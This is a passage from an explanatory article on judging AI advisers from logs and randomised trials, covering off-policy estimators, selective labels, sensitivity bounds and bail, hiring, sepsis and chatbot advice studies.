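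The log also needs overlap, even with the doubly robust estimator. For purchases in which nobody followed the advice, the estimator still produces a plausible number, but that number comes entirely from the outcome model because the log has no outcomes of followed advice to correct the model's errors.

Finally, the propensities must be correct, unless the analyst is using an outcome model that is itself correct. A website that picks articles at random can record the exact probability of each choice, but an analyst has to estimate the propensities of human buyers with a statistical model. Small errors matter most where buyers rarely follow the advice. If the analyst estimates a propensity at 2% when it is really 1%, those cases get half the weight they should, whereas estimating 81% instead of 80% makes almost no difference.

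Even a perfect estimate describes only the period in which the company kept the log. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, point out that standard methods use it as a forecast even though conditions change. People's tastes in music, for example, differ between weekdays and weekends and from season to season. Their estimator uses past data from comparable times, such as the same season, and an outcome model for the remaining differences. This would help a company whose suppliers are always slow in December more than one whose supplier had just closed its best factory.

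### Long sequences of advice

Each purchase in the log is a single decision, but a patient in intensive care may need a new decision every four hours. Doctors learn only at the end whether the whole treatment succeeded. To evaluate "always follow the adviser", an analyst needs patients whose doctors did what the adviser recommends at every step. The weight for such a patient is the product of the weights for all the steps.

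If doctors agree with each recommendation half the time, independently of the others, only about one patient in a million will match the advice at all 20 steps, and that patient will have a weight of about a million. Even with 80% agreement at each step, only about one patient in 87 will match.

Gottesman and colleagues tried four estimators of this type on the records of 19,275 sepsis patients, with histories of up to 20 steps. Survival scored 100 and death −100. Without self-normalisation, the estimates varied by many orders of magnitude more than that range. Self-normalised estimates were more believable, but they showed no clear difference between the algorithm's recommendations and the doctors' decisions, random treatment or no treatment. The algorithm looked better than the doctors under a doubly robust version, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers left out the outcome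 model.

That model, used on its own, gave far too high an estimate. It put the value of the algorithm's recommendations at about 70, when a score of 50 would already have meant that no patient died.

### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis, is the best-known attempt to evaluate medical advice in this way. Komorowski and colleagues built it by reinforcement learning, in which a program looks for the rule for choosing actions that earns the highest total reward. They developed it on 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital and ran the final test on 79,073 at 128 other hospitals. For every four-hour period, the system chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. It received 100 points if the patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died.

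The team built 500 versions of the AI Clinician, estimated the value of each by self-normalised weighting and kept the one with the highest lower confidence limit. Strictly, any patient whose doctor departed from the recommendations even once should have had a weight of zero. To keep these patients in the calculation, the team evaluated a softened rule that gives the recommended dose 99% of the time and some other dose 1% of the time. In the final test, the doctors' decisions scored 56.9 and the AI Clinician's scored 84.5.

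The size of that gain is a reason for caution. With 100 points for survival and −100 for death, a score of 84.5 implies that at most about 8% of patients would have died, whereas 16.4% of the test patients died in hospital. Halving the death rate by adjusting two treatments would be extraordinary, especially since the team noted that 10 to 15 years of attempts to find new sepsis treatments had all failed. The result also depended on the propensities. When the team kept the recommendations fixed and tried 500 different models of how doctors behave, the AI Clinician was clearly ahead in only 66.4% of them.

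The other main finding was that mortality was lowest where doctors' doses matched the recommendations. This amounts to replay on data in which nobody chose the doses at random, so it has the same weakness as the 84% in the purchase log.

In a long critique published in 2019, Jeter and colleagues objected that a rule of giving no drugs scored well. They also questioned the weighting method, the four-hour steps, the quality of the hospital data and how well the system's model of patients fitted the records, and they showed a patient for whom their own version of the system gave poor advice. Komorowski and colleagues fairly replied that this version was a different model, trained on only 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs, and that nothing follows from one hand-picked patient. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four-hour steps are coarse and that little can be inferred where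 the doctors and the system disagree. They defended their model of patients by reporting that it predicted a mortality of 22.47% under the doctors' own decisions, close to the real figure of 22.5%. But a close match for treatments that doctors usually give is little evidence that the model is accurate for those they rarely give, and the AI Clinician can only do better than the doctors by recommending something different.

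Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, had already warned in May 2018 that all estimators of this family were unreliable for sepsis treatment. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) cites a related criticism from 2019 that rare treatments for very ill patients can have high but noisy estimates. An algorithm that picks the treatment with the highest estimate will therefore tend to pick some whose estimates are high only by chance.

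Later systems had the same problem. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) reported that AI Clinician II beat both the doctors and the original AI Clinician under three different estimators. To limit the weights, the study capped the ratio for each patient's history at ten billion, which gives some idea of how uneven such weights can be. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) again treated lower mortality among patients whose doses matched the system's advice as a sign that following it could save lives. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) concluded that reliable benchmarks were still hard to obtain because the newer methods also depend on off-policy evaluation.

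Rhee's stroke study shows that a promising result can disappear under a further check. The recommendations seemed to improve on doctors' decisions by 0.0101 on the study's scale, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.0002). But the main outcome was disability after three months, which depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. When Rhee scored patients by how much better or worse they did than their initial condition predicted, the improvement shrank to 0.0025, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.291). Rhee treats this adjustment as a stress test, not a measure of what the drugs achieve, and the study covers a single registry. The study doesn't prove that the AI Clinician's advantage was false, but it is a good reason to test such claims in a similar way.

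### A health coach with seven users

Designers of AI systems can also use these methods to compare ways an adviser could behave. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) studied a health coach built on a large language model (LLM), a program trained to produce text. The coach discussed users' health with them, drawing on data from their wearable devices. Seven students took part and rated 280 of its 350 replies. The researchers wanted to know when the coach should use a tool, such as a web search or a program that analyses data, and whether its replies should be brief or detailed. They did not examine whether the students followed the advice or became healthier.

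The researchers estimated the value of four rules for using tools. They used a self-normalised estimator for results such as whether a search succeeded, and a doubly robust one for users' ratings. Always using a tool had the highest combined score, at 0.304 (95% range 0.001 to 0.524), while never using one scored 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198). But never using a tool did slightly better on users' ratings, and also on the other results before weighting, so its lower combined score depends on how the researchers weighted the parts. They used different weights for users with high and low health literacy.

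The estimates also suggested that constant tool use would harm some people, especially those with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. That would be important to know before changing the coach. But the researchers divided seven people into four groups, so at least one group had only one member, and differences between groups could just be differences between individuals.

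The system had not recorded the probability of each choice, so Ozolcer and Bae had to estimate these probabilities with a statistical model. For the choice of tool, the estimates differed from the observed frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average. Ozolcer and Bae capped the weights at 50 and acknowledged that errors in the estimated probabilities could still bias the results.

They evaluated each reply separately, so they don't claim to have measured a rule's value over a whole conversation. They also say the sample is too small for firm statistical conclusions and too narrow to generalise from, and they leave testing the new rules on real users to future work. But they call their method "stable enough" to guide changes to the coach without new user trials. That seems too strong for a study of seven students, particularly because they calculated their ranges by resampling conversations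 rather than students, which can't show how much the results might have differed with seven other students.

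## What if people ignored the advice for good reasons?

In the weighted estimate of 75%, the 100 unusual purchases in which buyers followed the advice represent the 400 in which they ignored it. That works if the buyers ignored it out of habit or haste, but not if they knew something the log doesn't record, such as a rumour of a strike at the recommended supplier.

Such hidden confounding can make the estimate too high or too low. If buyers avoided the recommended supplier when they knew it was in trouble, 60% is too high for the orders in which they ignored the advice. It is too low if they turned to the adviser only for the most awkward parts.

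### Outcomes that the decision hides

Hidden confounding is hard to detect because of the selective labels problem, which the bail trial also faced. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting it as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. The company wanted to know whether a computer could judge applications better than its loan officers. If an officer had approved a loan that the computer would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right, but a loan that the officer had refused and the computer would have approved had no repayment record, because it was never made.

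A refused loan can't default, so in lending the result of the recommended action is unknown only when the adviser recommended a loan and the lender refused it. But any supplier can succeed or fail, so the purchase log is missing that result for all 500 purchases in which buyers ignored the advice.

Some cases may never produce the outcome an analyst needs. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that when people find a case very easy to refuse, they all refuse it. If every loan officer turns down applicants with a certain history, the records contain no borrowers with that history, so there is no overlap. The computer's confidence about those applicants can't replace the missing results, because nobody can check whether it is justified.

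### From 42% to 92%

An analyst can work out the best and worst possible results without guessing at the missing outcomes. Buyers followed the advice in 500 purchases, and 420 succeeded. In the other 500, the recommended supplier might have failed every time or succeeded every time. Always following the adviser would have produced between 420 and 920 successes, a success rate of 42% to 92%.

The range is 50 percentage points wide because its width always equals the share of recommendations that buyers ignored, which was 50%. A log of a million purchases with the same adherence would give a range just as wide. The buyers' actual success rate of 71% is well inside the range for always following the advice. The range for always doing the opposite is 29% to 79%, and the two ranges overlap so much that we can't even tell from the log alone whether the adviser picks the better supplier more often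 than the worse one.

Extra assumptions narrow the range. If the director accepts that nobody has secret reasons for choosing a supplier of printer paper, the recommended supplier would have succeeded in 90 of the 100 routine purchases in which buyers ignored the advice. Only the 400 unusual ones remain in doubt, and the range becomes 51% to 91%. Suppose the director also assumes that buyers' hidden knowledge, if they had any, was sound, so that the recommended supplier would have done no better in the ignored purchases than in the followed ones of the same kind. Then the range narrows to between 51% and 75%. This still doesn't settle whether the company should let the adviser place orders by itself.

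Worst-case ranges are more useful when people rarely depart from the advice in the direction that hides the outcome. In the Wisconsin bail trial, the judge was stricter than the formula in only 70 of the 948 cases with a visible recommendation. D'Amour gives a formula for the width of the range around the difference in error costs between the judge and the algorithm:

width = (1 + ℓ) × (share of cases in which the judge is strict and the algorithm is lenient),

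where ℓ is the cost of being too strict with somebody harmless, relative to the cost of being too lenient with somebody who offends. If the two costs are equal, the width is 2 × 70/948, or about 15 percentage points. The factor of two arises because, in each hidden case, one of the two was right and the other wrong.

Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed the range further by also using cases in which the judge didn't see the recommendation. They concluded that the formula alone would have made significantly more errors than the judge about who would miss a court date or commit a new violent crime. In particular, it would more often have required cash bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

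*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also gives only a range when a judge sees more than the record contains. A single figure requires assuming overlap and no hidden confounding.

### How much hidden knowledge would it take?

A director might reasonably find the worst case too pessimistic, since the recommended supplier would have to fail in every purchase where buyers ignored the advice. A tipping-point analysis instead shows how wrong the 75% would have to be to change the decision.

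Keep the routine purchases at 90% and let q be the recommended supplier's success rate in the 400 unusual purchases in which buyers ignored the advice. The success rate from always following is then

(420 + 90 + 400 × q) / 1,000.

If q is 60%, this is 75%. If q is 50%, it is 71%, the same as the buyers achieved, so always following the advice gains nothing. If q is below 50%, the company would do worse by letting the adviser place the orders.

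A little inside knowledge among buyers could cause a ten-point drop. Suppose they ignored the adviser in 67 of those 400 purchases because they knew that the recommended supplier was certain to fail. If the recommended supplier would have succeeded in 60% of the other 333, the overall rate would be 50%. So the expected gain would disappear if buyers had a decisive reason for about one override in six.

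Even a slight ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones is enough for buyers to cancel the adviser's advantage. If q is 50%, the recommended supplier would have succeeded in 260 of the 500 unusual purchases (60 followed and 200 ignored) and failed in 240 (40 followed and 200 ignored). Buyers would then have followed the advice in 23% of the purchases where it would have worked and 17% of those where it wouldn't.

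Formal sensitivity models extend this reasoning to records with many details. A common type limits how much hidden reasons could change the odds of following the advice, meaning the chance of following it divided by the chance of ignoring it. For unusual purchases, the odds in the log are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If hidden reasons can change them by a factor of at most 1.25, the true odds for any order are between 0.2 and about 0.31. The analyst then finds the lowest and highest success rates that fit both the limit and the log.

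At the low end, suppose the odds of following the advice were 0.2 whenever the recommended supplier would have failed. The log contains 40 failures among the followed purchases, so there would be 40/0.2 = 200 more among the 400 ignored ones. That leaves 200 successes, which is the tipping point. The table repeats the calculation for other limits, with routine purchases still at 90% and no allowance for chance.

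| Largest factor by which hidden reasons change the odds | Chance of following an unusual recommendation | Success rate if always followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden reasons) | 20% | 75% |
| 1.25 | 17% to 24% | 71% to 78% |
| 1.5 | 14% to 27% | 67% to 80% |
| 2 | 11% to 33% | 63% to 83% |
| No limit | anything | 51% to 91% |

The first row is the weighted estimate and the last is the worst-case range. We can't tell from the log which row is right, but we can use the recorded details to judge how strong an unrecorded reason would have to be to matter. The odds of following the advice were 4 for routine purchases and 0.25 for unusual ones, so the kind of purchase changed the odds by a factor of 16. An unrecorded reason with far less influence than that could eliminate the gain. I would be reluctant to hand over the ordering to the adviser on this evidence.

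Many evaluations skip this step. According to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), earlier methods for selectively observed data mostly assumed there were no hidden confounders.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Comparing decision-makers can fill in some of the missing outcomes. If a strict judge detains certain kinds of defendants and a lenient judge releases them, the lenient judge's cases show how such defendants behave after release.

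*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) turns this into a method called contraction. Suppose a court assigns defendants to judges at random. The most lenient judge releases 90 out of every 100, and a stricter one releases 70, of whom ten miss a court date. To see whether an algorithm could beat the stricter judge, the analyst takes the 90 defendants the lenient judge released and removes the 20 the algorithm rates riskiest. The remaining 70 were all released, so their outcomes are on record. If only seven of them missed a court date, the algorithm has done better than the stricter judge while releasing the same number of people.

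Contraction works only if the judges receive similar defendants and differ in leniency. It can't evaluate a release rate above the most lenient judge's 90%. It also leaves out the ten people that judge detained. If the algorithm would have released some of them, the method tests a combination of the algorithm and the lenient judge, not the algorithm alone.

In the purchasing office, a buyer who nearly always follows the adviser is the equivalent of a lenient judge. Suppose one buyer follows 95 recommendations out of 100, and 73 of those 95 purchases succeed. If the buyer had followed all 100, between 73 and 78 would have succeeded. That range applies to everyone's orders, apart from chance error, if the company assigns orders to buyers at random and the buyer affects the outcome only through the choice of supplier. A buyer who is unusually good at chasing late deliveries would make the adviser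 look better than it is.

### Judges who overruled a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses differences between judges to study overrides of an algorithm's bail recommendations in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges. The court assigned judges more or less at random to defendants arrested at the same time and place. The algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

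A judge may override the algorithm because she disagrees with it about who is dangerous, or because she wants to release more people. To separate these reasons, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again if she had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

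Evaluating the advice requires estimating how some people whom judges detained would have behaved if released. If one judge had released everybody with a score below a certain level, the researchers could have used the misconduct rate in her cases. When no judge had done so, they plotted each judge's release rate for that group against the rate of misconduct among those released, drew a straight line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This assumes that the pattern among the judges continues beyond the data, but the line needed only a short extension for the lower-risk groups because many judges already released nearly everyone in them.

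An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of about 6 points. On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of the judges did worse than releasing the same number of people at random, but the standard error there was 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%.

Without the random assignment, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%, depending on whether the researchers filled in the missing outcomes with the best or worst possibilities. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the worst about the rest, the share was still at least 87%.

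The judges may have had aims other than preventing misconduct, although the law in that city didn't allow it. The results were similar when the researchers counted only new crimes, only missed court dates, or the estimated social cost of each offence. A stronger reason for caution in applying the result elsewhere is that these judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. A buyer who talks to suppliers every day may have much better reasons to override the advice.

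The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They did not override it significantly more or less often than their colleagues, so how often judges followed the algorithm did not show who had good reasons for overriding it. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second. But even with about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were generally too imprecise to show reliably how well any one judge performed, so a company would probably struggle to identify its best buyers from a log of 1,000 purchases.

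The Wisconsin trial, where the formula did worse than the judge, doesn't necessarily contradict these findings, because the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed and compared how well the algorithm and the judges chose whom to release. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the formula's recommendations as they stood, and these were harsher than the judge's decisions. An algorithm can be good at ranking people by risk and still recommend cash bail for too many of them.

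### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Outside the courts, decision-makers rarely get their cases at random. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. The researchers measured success mainly by how long workers stayed, because half of those whose jobs had ended had left within 99 days, after weeks of paid training.

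The test contained useful information, since workers stayed about 25% longer after firms introduced it. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant and left a higher-rated one unhired. On average, the 445 managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Workers hired by managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher stayed 6% to 7% less time. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more should have hired better workers.

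This comparison works only if managers at the same location had similar applicants and exceptions were real choices. The researchers couldn't see job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all turned the job down would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. They found similar results when they kept only groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this mistake was less likely.

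They could also observe some of the missing outcomes, because managers sometimes passed over a green applicant, hired a yellow one, and then hired the green one in a later month. Allowing for the different starting dates, the greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though this estimate was uncertain. The gap was clearer when managers had hired a red applicant first. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than those reds, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. A purchasing department could make a similar comparison if it often placed repeat orders with suppliers it had first rejected. But the outcomes of applicants who were never hired remain unknown, and those applicants may have been worse than the ones hired later.

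In the six firms with data on output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people, so these managers don't appear to have been accepting shorter stays in return for faster workers. They caution that managers' private knowledge may be more useful in skilled jobs. Such knowledge may explain why doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication, a finding by Finkelstein and others that Angelova and colleagues cite.

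### Following advice without believing it

People may follow an AI adviser to avoid blame, so a high adherence rate doesn't show that they think the advice is good. Similarly, an employee might book a hotel on her company's approved list, though she suspects the one next door is better, because nobody will blame her if the approved hotel is terrible.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model this with a judge who can release a defendant or choose the safe option of jail. Jailing somebody harmless has a cost c₁, and releasing somebody who offends has a cost c₂. A judge who wants to keep the expected cost as low as possible will release anyone whose chance of offending is at most

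c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

Now suppose that the algorithm recommends jail, and that the judge suffers an extra personal cost Δ if she releases the defendant anyway and he offends. Her limit falls to

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ).

If c₁ is 1, c₂ is 3 and Δ is 2, the limit drops from 25% to about 17%. If the judge puts a defendant's risk at 20% after taking the recommendation into account, she thinks release is the better decision but orders jail. The log records that she followed the advice, but not her doubts about it.

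The same fear of blame can discourage people from overriding the adviser unless they have strong reasons. The recommendations they still ignore are then especially likely to be bad, so the results of followed advice become a poorer guide to how the ignored advice would have turned out. A company that starts asking its buyers to justify every override may therefore see adherence rise while the log becomes harder to interpret.

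There is some evidence that this happens in courts. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests that a lenient recommendation reduces the judge's liability for a mistake. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reports that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same.

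Elections can also change how often judges follow advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and went back to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates changed little. An analyst who took adherence as a sign of trust would wrongly conclude that the judges had briefly trusted the algorithm more.

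People may also follow an algorithm's advice because it fits a stereotype they already hold. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, discusses this tendency, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. If a recruiter and an algorithm are biased against the same applicants, their agreement is not evidence that either is right.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that an algorithm should sometimes decline to make a recommendation when it is unsure. People could then act on what they know without having to override a recommendation. The purchase log would also record which supplier buyers choose without advice, though only for the purchases the adviser is least sure about.

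## What does a randomised trial of advice reveal?

Suppose the company runs the adviser on every purchase and stores its recommendation, but tosses a coin to decide whether the buyer sees it. Apart from chance differences, the two groups will be alike in everything that came before the toss, including unrecorded rumours of strikes. Buyers may still override the advice for private reasons, but those reasons can't distort a comparison between all the purchases where the advice was shown and all those where it was hidden.

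The adviser has to make a recommendation even when the buyer won't see it. Otherwise nobody could tell how often buyers choose the recommended supplier without seeing the advice.

### The effect of showing advice

Suppose buyers who see the advice behave as they did in the log. When the company hides the advice, buyers choose the recommended supplier in 50% of routine purchases and 10% of unusual ones. As before, routine purchases succeed 90% of the time with either supplier, and unusual ones succeed 60% of the time with the recommended supplier and 50% with the other.

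| | Advice hidden | Advice shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine: recommended supplier used | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Unusual: recommended supplier used | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| All: recommended supplier used | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Routine: success | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| Unusual: success | 51% | 52% | 1 point |
| All: success | 70.5% | 71.0% | 0.5 points |

The intention-to-treat effect is the effect of being offered advice, whether or not the buyer follows it. Here it is 0.5 percentage points, or five extra successful deliveries per 1,000 purchases. The finance officer needed this figure and could not get it from the log. If the adviser costs more per 1,000 purchases than five successful deliveries are worth, the company should stop paying for it, unless it can get buyers to use the advice better.

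An analyst who leaves out the purchases in which buyers saw the advice and ignored it brings back the confounding that the coin toss was meant to remove. The remaining purchases with visible advice succeed 84% of the time, which would make the effect look like 13.5 points.

### The purchases that advice changes

The finance officer needs only the 0.5-point figure, but a developer may also want to know how much the recommended supplier helped when the advice changed the buyer's choice. The next table sorts 1,000 purchases by what the buyer would do with and without the advice.

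| What the buyer would do | Routine | Unusual | Extra successes from showing the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the recommended supplier either way | 250 | 50 | 0 |
| Use the other supplier either way | 100 | 400 | 0 |
| Use the recommended supplier only if the advice is visible | 150 | 50 | 5 |

All five extra successes come from the 200 purchases in the last row, so the gain there is 5/200, or 2.5 percentage points. This is the complier effect, the effect of the recommended action in cases where showing the advice changes what people do.

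Nobody can see which row a particular purchase belongs to. A buyer who sees the advice and uses the recommended supplier might have done the same without it. But the trial does reveal the size of the last row. With the advice hidden, only the purchases in the top row go to the recommended supplier, and these are 30% of the total. With the advice visible, the purchases in the last row go there too, which raises the share to 50%. The last row therefore contains 20% of purchases.

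Let Y₁ and Y₀ be the success rates with the advice shown and hidden, and D₁ and D₀ the shares of purchases that go to the recommended supplier. Then

Y₁ − Y₀ = (D₁ − D₀) × complier effect,

because showing the advice does nothing in the other purchases. Rearranging gives

complier effect = (Y₁ − Y₀) / (D₁ − D₀) = 0.5 points / 0.20 = 2.5 points.

The recommended supplier's average advantage over all 1,000 purchases is 5 points, twice the complier effect. The complier effect is smaller because three-quarters of the purchases that the advice changes are routine, and the choice of supplier doesn't matter for those. Dividing the figures for unusual purchases alone gives 1/0.10, or 10 points, which is the true difference between the suppliers on those purchases.

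The trial gives no direct evidence about the 500 purchases in which buyers refuse the recommended supplier whether or not they receive the advice. The director needs that evidence because the whole gain from letting the adviser place orders by itself would come from 400 of those purchases. To get it, the company could add a third group in which it always orders from the recommended supplier. Kesavan and Kushwaha studied a similar question in their field experiment on merchants' overrides.

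### What the ratio takes for granted

The calculation assumes that showing the advice affects success only by changing which supplier buyers choose. Suppose seeing a recommendation also reminds buyers to phone whichever supplier they use to confirm the delivery date, and these calls raise the overall success rate by half a point. The intention-to-treat effect is now 1 point, and the ratio gives 5 points instead of 2.5. The finance officer still has the right answer, since the calls are a real benefit of having the adviser. But the developer would wrongly credit the extra half point to the choice of supplier, and dividing by 0.20 turns it into an error of 2.5 points.

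It also assumes that showing the advice never puts anyone off the recommended supplier, but some people do react that way. Suppose the advice moved 25% of purchases to the recommended supplier and drove 5% away. The difference would still be 20%. If the recommended supplier did as well as the other on the purchases it gained, but would have had a success rate 10 points higher on those it lost, the advice would reduce the overall success rate by half a point, and the ratio would be −2.5 points. The recommended supplier would look harmful even though it was never worse than the other.

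Finally, advice on one purchase must not affect another. A buyer who learns on Monday that the adviser favours a certain supplier for castings may remember this on Tuesday, when the advice is hidden. This makes the two groups more alike, so the effect looks too small. The company can avoid some of this by tossing the coin once per buyer instead of once per purchase. But differences between buyers then add to the chance error, and a company with 12 buyers would have only 12 tosses.

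### Why a good adviser can show almost no effect

The intention-to-treat effect is the share of decisions that the advice changes multiplied by the average benefit of changing them, so it's small if either is small. A satnav that always gives the fastest route saves no time for a driver who already takes that route or has turned the sound off. Both the share and the average benefit are small in the example, because the adviser changes only one purchase in five and most of those changes bring no benefit.

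Small effects need very large trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates p₀ and p₁, with a 5% two-sided test, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

purchases. The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With 70.5% and 71.0%, n is about 130,000. The two groups together would need 260 times as many purchases as the log contains.

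If buyers always used the recommended supplier when they saw the advice and the other supplier when they didn't, the rates would be 75% and 70%, and about 1,250 purchases per group would be enough. The actual effect is a tenth of that size, so detecting it takes roughly a hundred times as many purchases.

A trial with only 500 purchases in each group would have a 95% range of about 5.6 points on either side of its estimate. The range for the complier effect would be about 28 points on either side. The trial would probably find "no significant effect", and a careless reader might conclude that the adviser was useless.

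The company could run a smaller trial by including only unusual purchases, where the advice could matter, but it would still need about 39,000 per group, which is too many for most companies. Answering the director's question takes only about 1,900 purchases per group. That is enough to detect the difference between a 75% success rate when the company always uses the recommended supplier and 71% when buyers see the advice and decide for themselves. However, the company would have to follow the adviser's recommendation for every purchase in one group, even when a buyer would have had good reason to refuse it.

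### A judge, a judge with a score, and a score alone

A randomised trial in court may be unable to test an algorithm deciding alone, and some outcomes will be missing. The Wisconsin bail trial, which randomised whether the judge saw the PSA formula's recommendation, had both problems. Ben-Michael and colleagues built their framework to compare, under these conditions, decisions made by the human alone, by the human with the AI's advice, and by the AI alone.

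They count two kinds of mistake. A false negative is a signature bond for somebody who then offends, and a false positive is cash bail for somebody who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. The score for any way of deciding is

share of false negatives + ℓ × share of false positives,

where ℓ is again the cost of a false positive relative to a false negative. Lower scores are better.

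False positives can't be counted because of the selective labels problem, but random assignment makes it possible to measure the change in their number. Suppose a court has 1,000 cases in each group. Without the algorithm's advice, 560 people receive signature bonds and behave, and 190 receive them and offend. With the advice, the numbers are 575 and 185, so there are 5 fewer false negatives. Apart from chance, random assignment puts the same number of harmless people in each group, so if 15 more of them received signature bonds, 15 fewer received cash bail, which means 15 fewer false positives. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the advice prevented 20 mistakes per 1,000 cases, though nobody knows the total number of mistakes in either group.

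The method can be used even if the judge didn't record her reasons, or never follows the advice in some kinds of case. It assumes that the score affects the arrested person's behaviour only through the judge's order, which would be false if the judge told people their scores. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed only first arrests, to make it more plausible that what the judge saw in one case didn't affect another.

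Showing the judge the PSA made no significant difference to the judge's mistakes about who would commit a new crime. A large difference was unlikely, because the judge agreed with the recommendation only about 5.6 percentage points more often when it was visible. Unless seeing the PSA also led the judge to reject some recommendations they would otherwise have followed, it changed about one decision in 18. Even if every change had corrected a mistake, the error rate would have fallen by only 5.6 points.

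No group in the trial had its bail set by the formula alone, so the trial gives only a range for how the formula compares with the judge. Over all cases, that range favoured the judge if an unnecessary cash bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as a wrongly lenient decision. At lower ratios the result was unclear, and the data did not favour the formula at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. The same method can be used to assess an algorithm that the court never used, because the method needs only the algorithm's recommendation for each case. When the researchers gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an openly available language model, it also recommended cash bail for many more people who would have behaved without it.

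Comparing the judge with and without the score therefore tests the advice and its uptake together, while comparing the judge with the formula tests the advice alone. The analysis covered only about 40% of the enrolled cases and is meant to illustrate the method, not to give the final result. It also evaluates every decision by how the person would behave on a signature bond, so cash bail for somebody who would offend either way counts as correct even if it prevents nothing.

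### When to show the advice

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases where showing the PSA would help. The best simple rule they found was to show it only when a person had a warning flag for violence and high scores for both missing court and new crime. This rule reduced the judge's error rate by just one percentage point compared with never showing the PSA.

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, study when to show people a model's advice. For each case, they estimate how often people make mistakes with and without the advice, and show it only if it should reduce mistakes enough to justify using one of a limited number of showings. In their data on spotting fraudulent emails, people were right about 79% of the time without the advice and 76% with it. Showing the advice for at most 30% of emails, chosen by this rule, raised accuracy to about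 81%.

They then ran two studies with 545 participants. Some participants chose when to ask for advice, and for others the rule decided. With blurred images, participants were more accurate when the rule decided (80% correct against 77%), but with emails there was no significant difference. People followed the email advice 85% of the time when it arrived unasked and 96% of the time when they had requested it. If the model's answer had automatically replaced the participant's whenever the rule showed it, accuracy on the emails would have been 85% instead of 82%. Because the researchers knew the right answer to every item, they could measure how good the advice was separately from how often people followed it, which few real decisions allow.

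### Following advice without benefiting

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In the trial, 2,302 people, chosen to represent the UK population, each had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. They were randomly assigned to nine groups. People in eight of the groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while those in the ninth talked about hobbies. The eight groups differed in how cautious and how practical the model was told to be, and in whether it had the person's details.

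Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot had also given the hobby group advice about their hobbies, and 59.5% of them said they had followed it. Those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group straight after the conversation, but no better or worse than them at the follow-up.

People who said they had followed the advice improved by 0.11 more on the study's well-being scale than people who said they hadn't. The gap was larger in the hobby group, at 0.17, so it doesn't show that the advice helped. The placebo group in the Coronary Drug Project showed a similar pattern. Perhaps people who are ready to change something both follow advice and feel better, or people who want to please researchers report both.

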